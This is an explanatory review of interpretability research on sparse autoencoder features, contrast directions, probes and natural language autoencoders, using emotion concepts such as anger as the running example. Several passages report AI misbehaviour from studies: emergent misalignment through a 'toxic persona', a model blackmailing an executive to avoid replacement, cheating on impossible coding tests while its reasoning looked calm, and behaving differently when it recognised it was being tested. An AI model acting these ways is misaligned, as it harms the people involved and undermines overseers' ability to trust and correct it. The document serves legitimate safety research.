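Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a behavior that Anthropic called "answer thrashing". During training, the model sometimes worked out one answer to a mathematical or scientific question but kept writing another. In one case, the correct answer was 24, but the training process had wrongly rewarded 48. The model went back and forth between the two and wrote increasingly agitated comments about being unable to write the answer it believed. Anthropic's researchers found that SAE features with labels such as panic, anxiety and frustration were active during such episodes.

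Features can help someone find problems in a training run whether or not they are basic units. A company cannot read every transcript, but it can search them for passages where a panic feature is active and read those. The search might turn up other wrongly marked questions. A feature that mixed panic with frustration would work about as well for this purpose as two separate features.

It would be less helpful for finding out which emotion the model represented, or whether the representation contributed to the thrashing. The model's comments were agitated, and a feature that responds to panicked writing should fire when the model produces such writing, just as it would if the model were reading it in a novel. Activity before the first agitated word would be better evidence, as would a change in the thrashing when researchers turned the feature down. Anthropic discussed the episodes in its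 assessment of the model's welfare and did not conclude from the features that Claude feels panic.

### Personas behind emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. When researchers fine-tune a model on narrow examples of bad behaviour, such as code with hidden security flaws, it sometimes starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. This is called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used SAEs to look for the internal change that causes it in GPT-4o.

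They could not start from labelled examples of the cause, because they did not know what the cause was. Instead, they ran the same prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and passed both sets of activations through one SAE. Each feature then got a score:

changeᵢ = average of fᵢ after fine-tuning − average of fᵢ before

This score resembles the one for finding an anger feature, except that it compares two versions of a model instead of two sets of texts. The team then steered the model with the features whose activation had risen most and measured how often its answers became misaligned.

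One feature with an especially strong effect, which the team called the "toxic persona" feature, fired most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made their answers less misaligned. In evidence that didn't depend on the SAE, some misaligned reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before answering, referred to themselves as having a "bad boy" persona.

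This is strong evidence that features can help researchers discover things. The feature suggested that fine-tuning had strengthened a type of character the model had already learned from its training text, an explanation few would have guessed from a dataset of insecure code. It is weaker evidence that the feature is a basic unit, because other features, including several connected with sarcasm, also affected misalignment, and the toxic persona might itself be a bundle of traits that villains tend to share. The method also depends on what the SAE learned from the model before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning had created an entirely new concept, that SAE might have had no feature for it.

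### Describing activations in sentences

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are now an alternative to SAEs for this kind of exploratory work. They produce ordinary text instead of a list of features. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, says that SAEs have taught the company a great deal but that their output is still complex.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build an NLA from two copies of the language model they want to study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation h and writes a description z of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average of

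‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. An SAE's reconstruction error has the same form, but an SAE has to pass the information through a few active features, and an NLA has to pass it through words.

At first the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because it had never received an activation as input. The team therefore began by training both copies on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to each activation. After this stage, they accounted for 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning then made the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions from which the reconstructor could rebuild the activation accurately, and the reconstructor improved at the same time. The finished NLAs accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries accounted for at least 65 per cent, but on a different model and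 at a different depth, so comparing these figures does not show which method is better.

The descriptions don't have to be true, or even readable, to score well. The two copies could in principle develop a private code. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

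The descriptions that NLAs produce contain many false statements, and further training did not make them rarer. Given a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA named a particular source that the passage never mentioned. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than details, and statements that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Removing a true statement usually damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a single statement was true. An NLA can therefore rebuild most of an activation from a partly false description. Similarly, a good reconstruction score for an SAE does not guarantee that each active feature correctly describes what the model represents.

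| | SAE | NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Output for one activation | a list of active features with their strengths | a few short paragraphs |
| Vocabulary | the features in its dictionary | anything it can put into words |
| Same activation, run twice | same result | wording and claims can differ |
| Step left to the researcher | working out what each feature means | working out which claims to believe |
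| Way to intervene | change a feature's value | edit the text and rebuild the activation |

The main attraction of sentences is that they can describe how concepts fit together, which Chalmers found missing from a list of active features. An NLA can produce a sentence that specifies whether the model represents the user as angry or predicts that its answer will make the user angry, although such a specific claim may be wrong. SAE features are better for counting, because each feature gives a number that researchers can compare across millions of tokens.

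Some of the best evidence for NLAs comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Well before the model wrote any Russian, the NLA descriptions repeatedly suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker. One prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the team changed "vodka" to "champagne". This led the team to look for and find faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

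The researchers also tested whether editing a description would change the model's behaviour. In the description for the couplet about the rabbit, they replaced the rabbit with a mouse and changed related words. They then rebuilt an activation from each version of the text and steered the model with the difference between the two activations. This worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

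Researchers can check NLA descriptions against SAE features. In one test, they rigged a calculating tool to return 492 for a sum, but Claude Opus 4.6 answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. The researchers then traced which SAE features influenced the answer and found features for numbers ending in 91 that were active while the model was still reading the problem. More broadly, SAE features tended to support the NLA descriptions, although the descriptions were often too specific for a close comparison.

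The model's own MLP neurons may be an even simpler alternative, since they need no extra training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. In related work, the two researchers found that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once. If that holds widely, polysemantic neurons are a weaker reason for using SAEs than researchers assumed in 2023.

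### Priorities at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, hoping to find a readable representation of any activation. The team had judged progress largely by how well SAEs rebuilt activations at a given level of sparsity. The scores improved, but the team could not tell what a better score meant for its goals. It learned more by trying SAEs on practical tasks, where the results were often poor.

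The post describes SAEs as "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery" of things such as a model's hidden goal or its representations of which people and things it has facts about. For a concept that researchers have already identified, it recommends collecting examples instead. Nanda and colleagues point to Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model showed no misaligned behaviour, apparently because it recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it. Nanda's team gave SAEs a lower priority because their benefits did not seem to justify the field's investment, but accepted that more ambitious work on taking models apart might yet succeed.

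Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. Its interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components, and SAEs were central to that project. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), the team now focuses more on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing model cognition at different levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it more urgent to inspect their activations. Another is the need to explain actual misbehaviour, including attacks on real computer systems.

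These decisions are about research priorities and don't settle whether basic units exist. Anthropic has also continued to develop SAEs. *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June called them a valuable tool and introduced turn-averaged SAEs, a variant designed around whole turns of a conversation. By October, the team was also reporting improvements to the Jacobian lens, a newer Anthropic technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers.

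## The view that labelled examples give better concept directions

A researcher who wants to know how a model represents anger doesn't need an SAE to discover the concept. They can compute a contrast direction, which is the average activation on angry passages minus the average on calm ones. They can also use the same passages to train a probe, a simple classifier that distinguishes activations on angry passages from those on calm ones. Both methods use examples labelled for anger, whereas an SAE may split anger across several features, combine it with disgust in one feature, or have no feature for it.

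Contrast directions make sense under the same assumption as SAEs, that an activation is a sum of concept directions. Let dᵢ be the direction of concept i, and let aᵢ and cᵢ be its average strength in the angry and calm texts. Then

contrast direction = Σ (aᵢ − cᵢ) dᵢ

Any concept that is equally strong in both sets cancels out. Suppose anger averages 4 in the angry texts and 0 in the calm ones, while writing in capital letters averages 1.5 and 0.5. The difference between the two sets is then 4 times the anger direction plus 1 times the capitals direction. Matching the use of capitals more closely would give a purer anger direction. More examples also help, because accidental differences in topic tend to average out. But if angry texts always differ from calm ones in some other way, more examples will not remove that difference.

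### From a sentiment neuron to emotion directions

The approach is older than the use of SAEs on language models. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews. They then fitted a classifier to labelled reviews and found that a single neuron carried most of the information about whether a review was positive or negative. Fixing the neuron's value changed the tone of the reviews the model wrote. In 2023, Curt Tigges and colleagues found a sentiment direction in newer language models that influenced the models' output and reflected context such as negation. In the same year, Andy Zou and colleagues found directions for several emotions, as part of an approach they called representation engineering. Steering with these directions could change how often a model refused requests.

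### How Anthropic computed its emotion vectors

The most detailed study of this kind is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues computed directions, which they call emotion vectors, for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The model wrote the labelled examples itself. For each emotion word, the team asked it for 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, such as an eviction notice or a neighbour's fallen tree. This gave 1,200 stories per emotion and about 205,000 in total. The team banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the model had to convey anger through details such as a broken mug or a torn-up letter.

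The team then ran the stories back through the model and recorded the residual stream. Within each story they averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, because the emotion should be clear by then. Averaging again over all the stories for emotion e gives a mean activation mₑ. The team subtracted m̄, the mean across the different emotions:

vₑ = mₑ − m̄

Every set consists of short stories about people with feelings, and this step removes much of what they have in common. The anger vector therefore captures how anger differs from the average emotion, which is not quite the same as how angry text differs from neutral text.

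Some vectors still responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the team recorded activations on emotionless dialogues about subjects such as programming and history. They found the main directions along which these activations varied, enough to account for half of the variance, and removed them from every emotion vector. Removing a direction p of length 1 from a vector v gives v − (v·p)p. As an invented example, suppose the mean for anger is (5, 4, 2) and the mean across emotions is (2, 3, 2). The difference is (3, 1, 0). If activations on the neutral dialogues vary mainly along (0, 1, 0), removing that direction leaves (3, 0, 0). The team's main findings also held without this step.

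The main text of the paper does not compare the emotion vectors with SAE features. One of its authors, Wes Gurnee, explored emotion-related dictionary features early in the project, and that work helped set the project's direction. The study is evidence that labelled examples can give good directions, but it does not show whether a dictionary would have done as well.

### Tests on unnamed emotions

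To test whether emotion vectors respond to more than emotional words, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 12 messages that each suggest an emotion without naming it. In the message for anger, a coworker takes credit for the user's work and wins a promotion. The team measured the activation on the last token before the model's reply and compared its direction with each of the 12 vectors. The matching vector generally stood out. The "loving" vector was active for all 12 messages, perhaps because the model was about to reply sympathetically.

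Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers, describes another test, in which a user says they have taken some Tylenol and asks for advice. As the dose rises to a life-threatening level, activation of the "afraid" vector increases and activation of the "calm" vector falls. Only the number in the message changes, so the vectors must reflect something about what the dose means.

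The vectors also handled negation in later layers. In early layers, the reading at the emotion word was similar whether the statement said someone was feeling the emotion or was not. By the late layers, the reading for the negated statement had dropped to almost zero.

To check whether the vectors affected output, the team used them to steer the model as it completed a sentence about how "he feels". Each vector made its own emotion word more likely and the words for other emotions less likely. The team also worried that the vectors might carry over events from the stories, so they steered the model and asked it what had just happened. It replied that it had no context and did not invent events such as an eviction or a fallen tree.

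### Effects on preferences and behaviour

Sofroniew and colleagues next tested whether the vectors influence the model's stated preferences. They asked the model to choose between every pair of 64 activities, in both orders, for a total of 4,032 choices. They converted these choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

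The team then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured how active the emotion vectors were on the words describing the activity. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the activity's Elo score at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

To test whether the vectors influenced the choices, the team steered the model while it read half of the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised those activities' Elo scores by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity that would otherwise be chosen half the time would be chosen about 77 per cent of the time after a 212-point rise and about 15 per cent of the time after a 303-point fall. Across 35 emotions, the vectors that had correlated most strongly with preference also tended to have the largest effects (r = 0.85). Much of this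 pattern seems to depend on how pleasant the emotion is.

The added vector was half as long as an average activation, which is strong enough steering that the model could lose track of what it was reading. The team asked it to describe defrauding elderly people while steering with "blissful". At a strength of 0.3, it called the activity delightful and heartwarming. At 0.5, the strength used in the preference experiment, it no longer mentioned fraud and talked about brightening someone's day. Some of the change in preference may therefore come from the model misreading the options.

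The behavioural experiments used much weaker steering, so this problem matters less there. In one scenario, the model plays an email assistant that learns it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs. Steering towards "desperate" at a strength of 0.05 raised the rate to 72 per cent, and steering away from "calm" raised it to 66 per cent. Steering the opposite way with either vector reduced the rate to zero. Steering towards "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so the effect doesn't simply depend on whether an emotion is pleasant.

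Steering with the anger vector had a less regular effect. Blackmail was most common at a strength of about 0.025 and became rarer with stronger steering. At 0.1, the model wrote furious messages that revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Anyone who measured only the blackmail rate at that strength might conclude that the vector did little.

The team also gave the model seven programming tasks whose tests no legitimate solution could pass. As the team raised the strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to 0.1, the share of runs in which the model cheated rose from about 5 to about 70 per cent. In some of these runs, the model's written reasoning stayed calm and methodical, so someone reading only the text would have missed the vector's influence. The vector therefore affected more than tone. These results do not show that the model feels desperate, as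 the team stresses.

### Detection and steering in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with methods that use labelled examples. It tested two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from the labels of Gemma Scope features, so each concept had a feature that supposedly represented it, which should have favoured the SAEs.

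For each concept, the team assembled 72 training examples that contained it and 72 that did not. A language model wrote the positive examples, and the negative ones were ordinary responses from Gemma. Each example cost less than $0.00006, so the whole set cost less than a cent. The detection test used new examples, including difficult ones in which a related word had a different meaning. The test's score, AUROC, is the probability that a method rates a text with the concept higher than one without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

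In the steering test, a language model gave each response three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 3 / (½ + 1 + 1) = 1.2. If any rating is zero, the overall score is zero, so a method cannot score well by making the model repeat "anger" endlessly.

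| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Contrast direction | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

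Contrast directions beat SAE features on both tasks. However, when Wu and colleagues chose the best feature using the labelled examples instead of the published label, the SAE's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing about nine-tenths of the gap. The dictionaries usually contained a good detector, but the label was attached to the wrong feature. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts, which partly explains the poor results.

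The detection test was probably fairly easy, since a classifier using only word counts scored 0.914. That classifier doesn't use the model's representation of a concept, but it can learn the word choices typical of the language model that wrote the examples. Probes and contrast directions can pick up the same patterns, so the test may overstate how well they would do on ordinary text.

The steering results give less support to the view that labelled examples give better directions in general. Probes were excellent detectors but steered worse than SAE features. Contrast directions did better than SAEs on only about 60 per cent of concepts and were far behind prompting. The best directions came from ReFT-r1, a method that trains for detection and steering together. A researcher with labelled examples therefore still has to choose a method that suits the task.

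Wu and colleagues also released contrast and ReFT-r1 directions for all roughly 16,000 concepts in a Gemma Scope dictionary. At the price above, examples for that many concepts would cost less than $150. Labelled methods can therefore produce a set of directions as large as an SAE dictionary, although the list of concepts here came from an SAE.

### Probing 113 datasets

AxBench gave SAEs only one feature per concept. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) let a classifier combine up to 128 features. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, including recognising happiness in tweets and picking out front-page headlines. For each task, they selected the features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on them. They compared this classifier with five other kinds that worked directly on the model's activations.

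The comparison tested whether someone who chooses the method that does best on a validation set would get better results on new data if SAE classifiers were among the options. With up to 1,024 training examples, the SAE classifier did best on the validation set in 14 of the 113 tasks, but including it made the average result on new data slightly worse.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs gave no meaningful advantage on average when they reduced the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 per cent, or flipped up to half of the labels. SAEs had a better chance of helping when good training data were scarce, because a classifier that works on thousands of raw numbers can easily fit chance patterns in a small dataset, and a short list of meaningful features might prevent this. In eight further tasks, where the test examples differed from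 the training examples, for instance because they were in another language, the SAE classifiers often did worse than ordinary ones.

One of these tasks was to recognise the phrase "living room". Of the eight features in the classifier, one responded to mentions of living rooms, but another responded to objects and materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature improved the AUROC by 0.024. Irrelevant features therefore explain only some of the failure, because the task of recognising politicians seemed to need all eight.

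In March 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a similar experience when trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A probe on the activations was almost perfect, even for kinds of prompts not in its training data. A single SAE feature could not fit even the training data well. A classifier with about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompts but did worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. The team also trained a probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations, and it did worse on unfamiliar prompts than the probe on the originals. This suggests that the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent.

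These results are weak evidence about whether features are real. A probe could outperform even a real anger feature, because the probe can also use everything else in the activation that correlates with anger.

### Choosing features by their effect on output

In AxBench, choosing features with labelled examples greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that the features that detect a concept often differ from those that make the model express it. They propose an "output score" to find the features that make the model express it.

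To compute it, they first multiply a feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into scores for the next token. This gives the 20 tokens that the feature promotes most. They then give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and turn the feature up strongly. Among the 20 tokens, they take the one that now ranks highest. If its rank is r, its probability is p and the vocabulary has V tokens, they calculate

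(1 − r/V) × p

and subtract the same quantity without the intervention. Any token with a substantial probability ranks near the top, so the output score is usually close to p. An anger feature would score well if turning it up made a word such as "furious" a likely continuation.

In one of their examples, a feature fires reliably on the word "primary" but has an output score of almost zero. Turning it up has little effect at first, then makes the model repeat "school", as if continuing a phrase about primary schools. Another feature promotes the word "hair" and has an output score of 0.81, even though the words that activate it are not about hair. Moderate steering with this feature makes the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Arad and colleagues found that few features are good at both detection and output. Detectors are most common in early layers and output features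 in late ones.

They then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B and dropped features with low output scores. The last two rows of the table below are their results, and the others come from Wu and colleagues.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Contrast direction | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
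| SAE, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The best SAE scores are roughly three times the original ones and higher than the scores for contrast directions at both layers. Choosing features explains only part of the improvement. Arad and colleagues got higher scores than Wu and colleagues even without the filter, so other differences in how the two groups ran the test must also matter. The filter multiplied the score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. It also favours SAEs in the comparison. Each AxBench concept comes from one feature, so removing a weak feature removes its concept from the average, while the scores for contrast directions still cover all the concepts. If the anger feature is among those removed, the good performance of the remaining features does little to help someone who wants to steer towards anger.

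Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reran the benchmark and also got higher scores for SAEs. They replaced automatic labels with the tags that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to physics. They counted a feature as present in a post if it fired on a large enough share of the post's tokens, and measured how well its presence matched each tag. They also required a minimum output score, kept the 50 best pairs of features and tags, and chose a separate steering strength for each pair.

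On several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though less well than prompting. This comparison was also uneven. The tags were simpler than AxBench's concepts, and prompting scored higher on the tags than it had in AxBench. The selection again left out tags with no good feature, and Jørgensen and Hansen did not compute contrast directions for the tags. Their results also raise a question about Arad and colleagues' explanation, because dropping the requirement for a high output score made only a modest difference. Accurate labels may account for more of the improvement.

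*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) confirms that the features with the strongest statistical link to a behaviour are not the best set for steering. It finds that features with directions similar to a probe's tend to steer about equally well, and suggests adding these neighbours to the selection. The method uses a direction learned from labelled examples to improve steering with an SAE.

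The evidence against SAEs for steering is therefore weaker than it looked in early 2025. A well-chosen feature can match or beat a simple contrast direction. But a researcher with enough labelled examples to choose the feature could also train a direction on them, and ReFT-r1 still outperformed the filtered SAE features at layer 20.

### SAE features and contrast directions for six emotions

The most relevant comparison for anger is by Han, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified Paradigm of Concept Editing in Large Language Models*. They tried to make Llama-3-8B and Gemma 2 2B express happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise or disgust, using 1,200 sentences from Zou and colleagues' work on representation engineering and another 1,200 that GPT-4 wrote.

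To find an SAE feature for anger, the researchers gave the model a situation followed by words such as "You feel", and calculated how much each active feature contributed to the probability of the answer "anger". They took the ten features with the largest contributions and turned each one up very high. They identified the anger feature as the one that made the model repeat "anger" over and over. This procedure uses labelled examples and selects features by their effect on output, so it avoids both problems that AxBench exposed.

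GPT-4 then rated how strongly the text expressed the emotion before and after each edit. The table gives the percentage of successful edits, averaged over the six emotions. A dash means the team could not find a set of features for the emotions at that layer.

| Model and layer | SAE feature | Contrast direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, layer 5 | – | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 20 | 97.5 | 82.8 |
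| Llama-3-8B, layer 30 | 73.5 | 61.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 5 | – | 100 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 15 | – | 98.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 24 | 95.6 | 47.3 |

Han and colleagues conclude that SAEs are the most reliable method, and the SAE had the higher average wherever they found features. The difference was especially large for anger at layer 30 of Llama, at 76 per cent for the SAE and 47 for the contrast direction, although the contrast direction did better for happiness. In one example, about finding an old photo album, the SAE feature made the model write that the reader was angry at their parents for hiding it. The contrast direction produced only a vague passage about "a strong emotion" and remembered words.

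However, someone who wants an angrier model can choose the layer, and the contrast direction's best score was higher than the SAE's in both models. The contrast direction reached 100 per cent in each, while the SAE reached 97.5 and 95.6. For Gemma, the SAE had features for all the emotions at only one of the three layers. The study supports using SAE features for editing at late layers, but it doesn't show that someone with labelled examples would generally do better with an SAE.

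### When labelled examples mislead

Labels can also give false confidence, as Sofroniew and colleagues found when they looked for lasting emotional states. Their emotion vectors mostly follow whichever emotion matters for the text at hand. To test whether the model also represents a speaker's underlying mood while the speaker talks about something else, they generated dialogues in which a speaker had one of 15 emotions, and trained a single probe to recognise the emotion across five kinds of situation.

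| Situation | Accuracy on held-out dialogues |
|---|---|
| Speaker expresses the emotion naturally | 71% |
| Speaker hides the emotion | 76% |
| Speaker discusses a neutral topic | 39% |
| Speaker writes a story | 76% |
| Speaker discusses other people | 83% |

Guessing would be right about 7 per cent of the time, so the probe seemed to detect emotions that the speakers never expressed. The team then ran it on a large collection of ordinary documents. The passages with the highest readings had little recognisable emotional content, and even those readings were low. The team suspected that the probe had learned quirks of the generated dialogues. The held-out dialogues came from the same source and probably had the same quirks, so a good score on them could not rule out this problem.

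The original emotion vectors passed this check, because in ordinary documents they activated most strongly on passages about the right emotions. SAE researchers routinely read the passages that activate a feature most strongly, and the failure of the mixed probe is a reason to do the same for directions that come with a label.

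## Does a feature labelled "anger" respond to anger?

SAE features usually get their labels from the passages that activate them most strongly. A label is therefore a guess about the rest of a feature's behaviour, based on a small and unusual sample. The label can also be vague. A feature labelled "anger" may fire on angry words, on descriptions of angry people, or just before the model writes an angry answer.

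### Five things an anger feature could track

| The feature tracks | Example of where it would fire |
|---|---|
| the word | "anger" in "he felt no anger at all" |
| anger as a topic | a calm encyclopaedia entry on rage and blood pressure |
| a character's anger | a story in which a woman tears up a letter and slams the door |
| the user's anger | a complaint from a customer whose order has gone missing three times |
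| the tone of the coming reply | the last token before the model writes something furious |

A furious speech in a novel could activate several of these features at once, so researchers can't tell them apart by comparing angry texts with neutral ones, the usual way to search for a feature. They need texts in which one kind of anger occurs without the others, such as an angry complaint that will get a calm reply.

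Sofroniew and colleagues tested their emotion vectors on texts of this kind. They wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion differs from the one a good reply would express. They measured the vectors at the end of each message and again at the last token before the reply, and the correlation between the two sets of readings was only 0.11. The readings just before the reply correlated more strongly with the emotion in the reply (r = 0.87) than the readings from the user's message did (r = 0.59).

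In further tests on dialogues, the team found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another, almost at right angles to it, for the other speaker's. It made little difference which speaker was the human and which was the AI assistant. The model may therefore represent the user's anger with one direction during the user's turn and another during its own.

The anger vector was also active while the model reasoned about the harm a request could do, even though the request wasn't angry. A user had asked for ways to get young, low-income players to spend more on a game with chance-based rewards.

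These directions show that the model distinguishes at least some kinds of anger, so "anger" is an imprecise label. The directions came from labelled examples, however, so an SAE might not have a separate feature for each kind.

### Concepts, traits and attitudes

A feature can fire whenever expected and still not represent a concept in the philosopher's sense. Chalmers gives the example of the sycophancy feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which is active when the model is being sycophantic. One can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the feature may correspond to a trait of the model rather than a concept it has. The concept might also be active, for instance if the model has the explicit goal of being sycophantic, but Chalmers does not think the published results make this clear.

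Having the concept of anger is different from being angry. A toddler can have a tantrum without the concept, and a psychologist can use it while calm. A feature that activates only when the model writes in an angry tone might therefore track angry behavior rather than the concept. A feature that also activates on descriptions of angry characters, calm discussions of anger and denials of anger is a better candidate for the concept.

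Chalmers also suggests that some features may correspond to whole propositions, such as "this code is unsafe", or to attitudes, such as uncertainty. An "anger" feature might represent the proposition that the user is angry. Chalmers therefore treats "feature" as a neutral term that includes concepts but isn't limited to them.

In discussing other methods, Chalmers distinguishes two kinds of evidence that a system represents something. The first is evidence that an internal state carries information about the thing, meaning that the two vary together. The second is evidence that the system uses that state to produce its output. Labels based on the text that activates a feature provide only the first kind.

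### How language models write and score labels

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced automatic labelling for neurons, which SAE researchers later adopted. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation. It then used the explanation to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of a text. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so a perfect explanation scores 1. According to OpenAI's announcement, most explanations for GPT-2's 307,200 neurons scored poorly, and only a little over 1,000 reached 0.8.

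Paulo, Mallen and colleagues adapted the method to SAEs in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). For each feature, they showed 40 short excerpts to Llama 3.1 70B, with the activating tokens marked, and asked for a description. Predicting a value for every token takes a lot of compute, so they also introduced scores that need less. In detection, a language model uses the label to decide which excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, it decides whether the marks in an excerpt are on the right tokens. A label that identifies the right words but ignores their context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

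When people rated how well the labels fitted, their ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with the original score and 0.59 with detection scores. The team estimated that a million labels cost about $200 to write but almost $6,000 to check by detection.

Paulo and colleagues found that SAE features scored significantly higher than neurons, which suggests that the features are easier to describe. However, features from models with random weights can have similar scores.

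Individual labels can also be badly wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that picked out places in Italy almost perfectly (AUROC 0.989), but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a search of the labels for "Italy" would have missed it.

Output features, which shape what the model writes more than they detect a concept, may also get poor labels. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes Gemma 2 9B write words connected with reputation, but its detection score is only 0.6, when guessing would give about 0.5. A feature that prepares the model to write angrily might have the same problem. It could fire after insults, unfair decisions and stage directions, which have little in common except that angry text is likely to follow.

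### Why the strongest examples mislead

A feature's strongest activations might all be on passages about people shouting in rage, while its middling ones include passionate speeches and football commentary, and its weakest include thunderstorms. Someone who read only the top examples would call it "anger", but "intensity" might be a better label for the whole range. If most of the activations are weak, "anger" describes only a minority of them.

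Paulo and colleagues measured this effect by testing labels on excerpts from ten levels of activation, from weak to strong. Labels based on the strongest examples were concise and good at ruling out text that didn't activate the feature. But they missed more of the text that did, especially at the weaker levels. Labels based on examples from the whole range did better overall, though some were too broad to be informative.

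A scoring method can hide the problem if it relies on the same strongly activating examples. One measure that Anthropic researchers describe in their online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, deliberately gives strong activations more weight. This is reasonable if weak activations are mostly noise, but less suitable for someone who wants to treat every nonzero activation as a sign of anger.

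### An anger feature in GPT-2 Small

Neuronpedia lists a GPT-2 Small feature that GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled "words related to the emotion of anger". GPT-4o mini later labelled it "references to the emotion of anger". It is feature number 17,628 in a dictionary of 24,576, and it fires on 0.012 per cent of tokens.

Only the first of these two similar labels fits what the feature can do. This SAE reads the residual stream before the first layer, where the activation contains only the token's embedding and information about its position, because no attention block has yet moved anything between tokens. The feature therefore responds identically to "anger" in "I shook with anger" and in "I felt no anger", provided the word is in the same position. If it fires on "rage", it also fires on "rage" in "all the rage". And it can't fire on "red" in "she saw red" without also firing on "red" in descriptions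 of paint.

Neuronpedia also lists the ten tokens that the feature's direction promotes most in the model's output. "Anger" scores highest, at 3.56, while "rage" and "fury" each score about 2.2. The others include words for related emotions, such as resentment, frustration and disgust.

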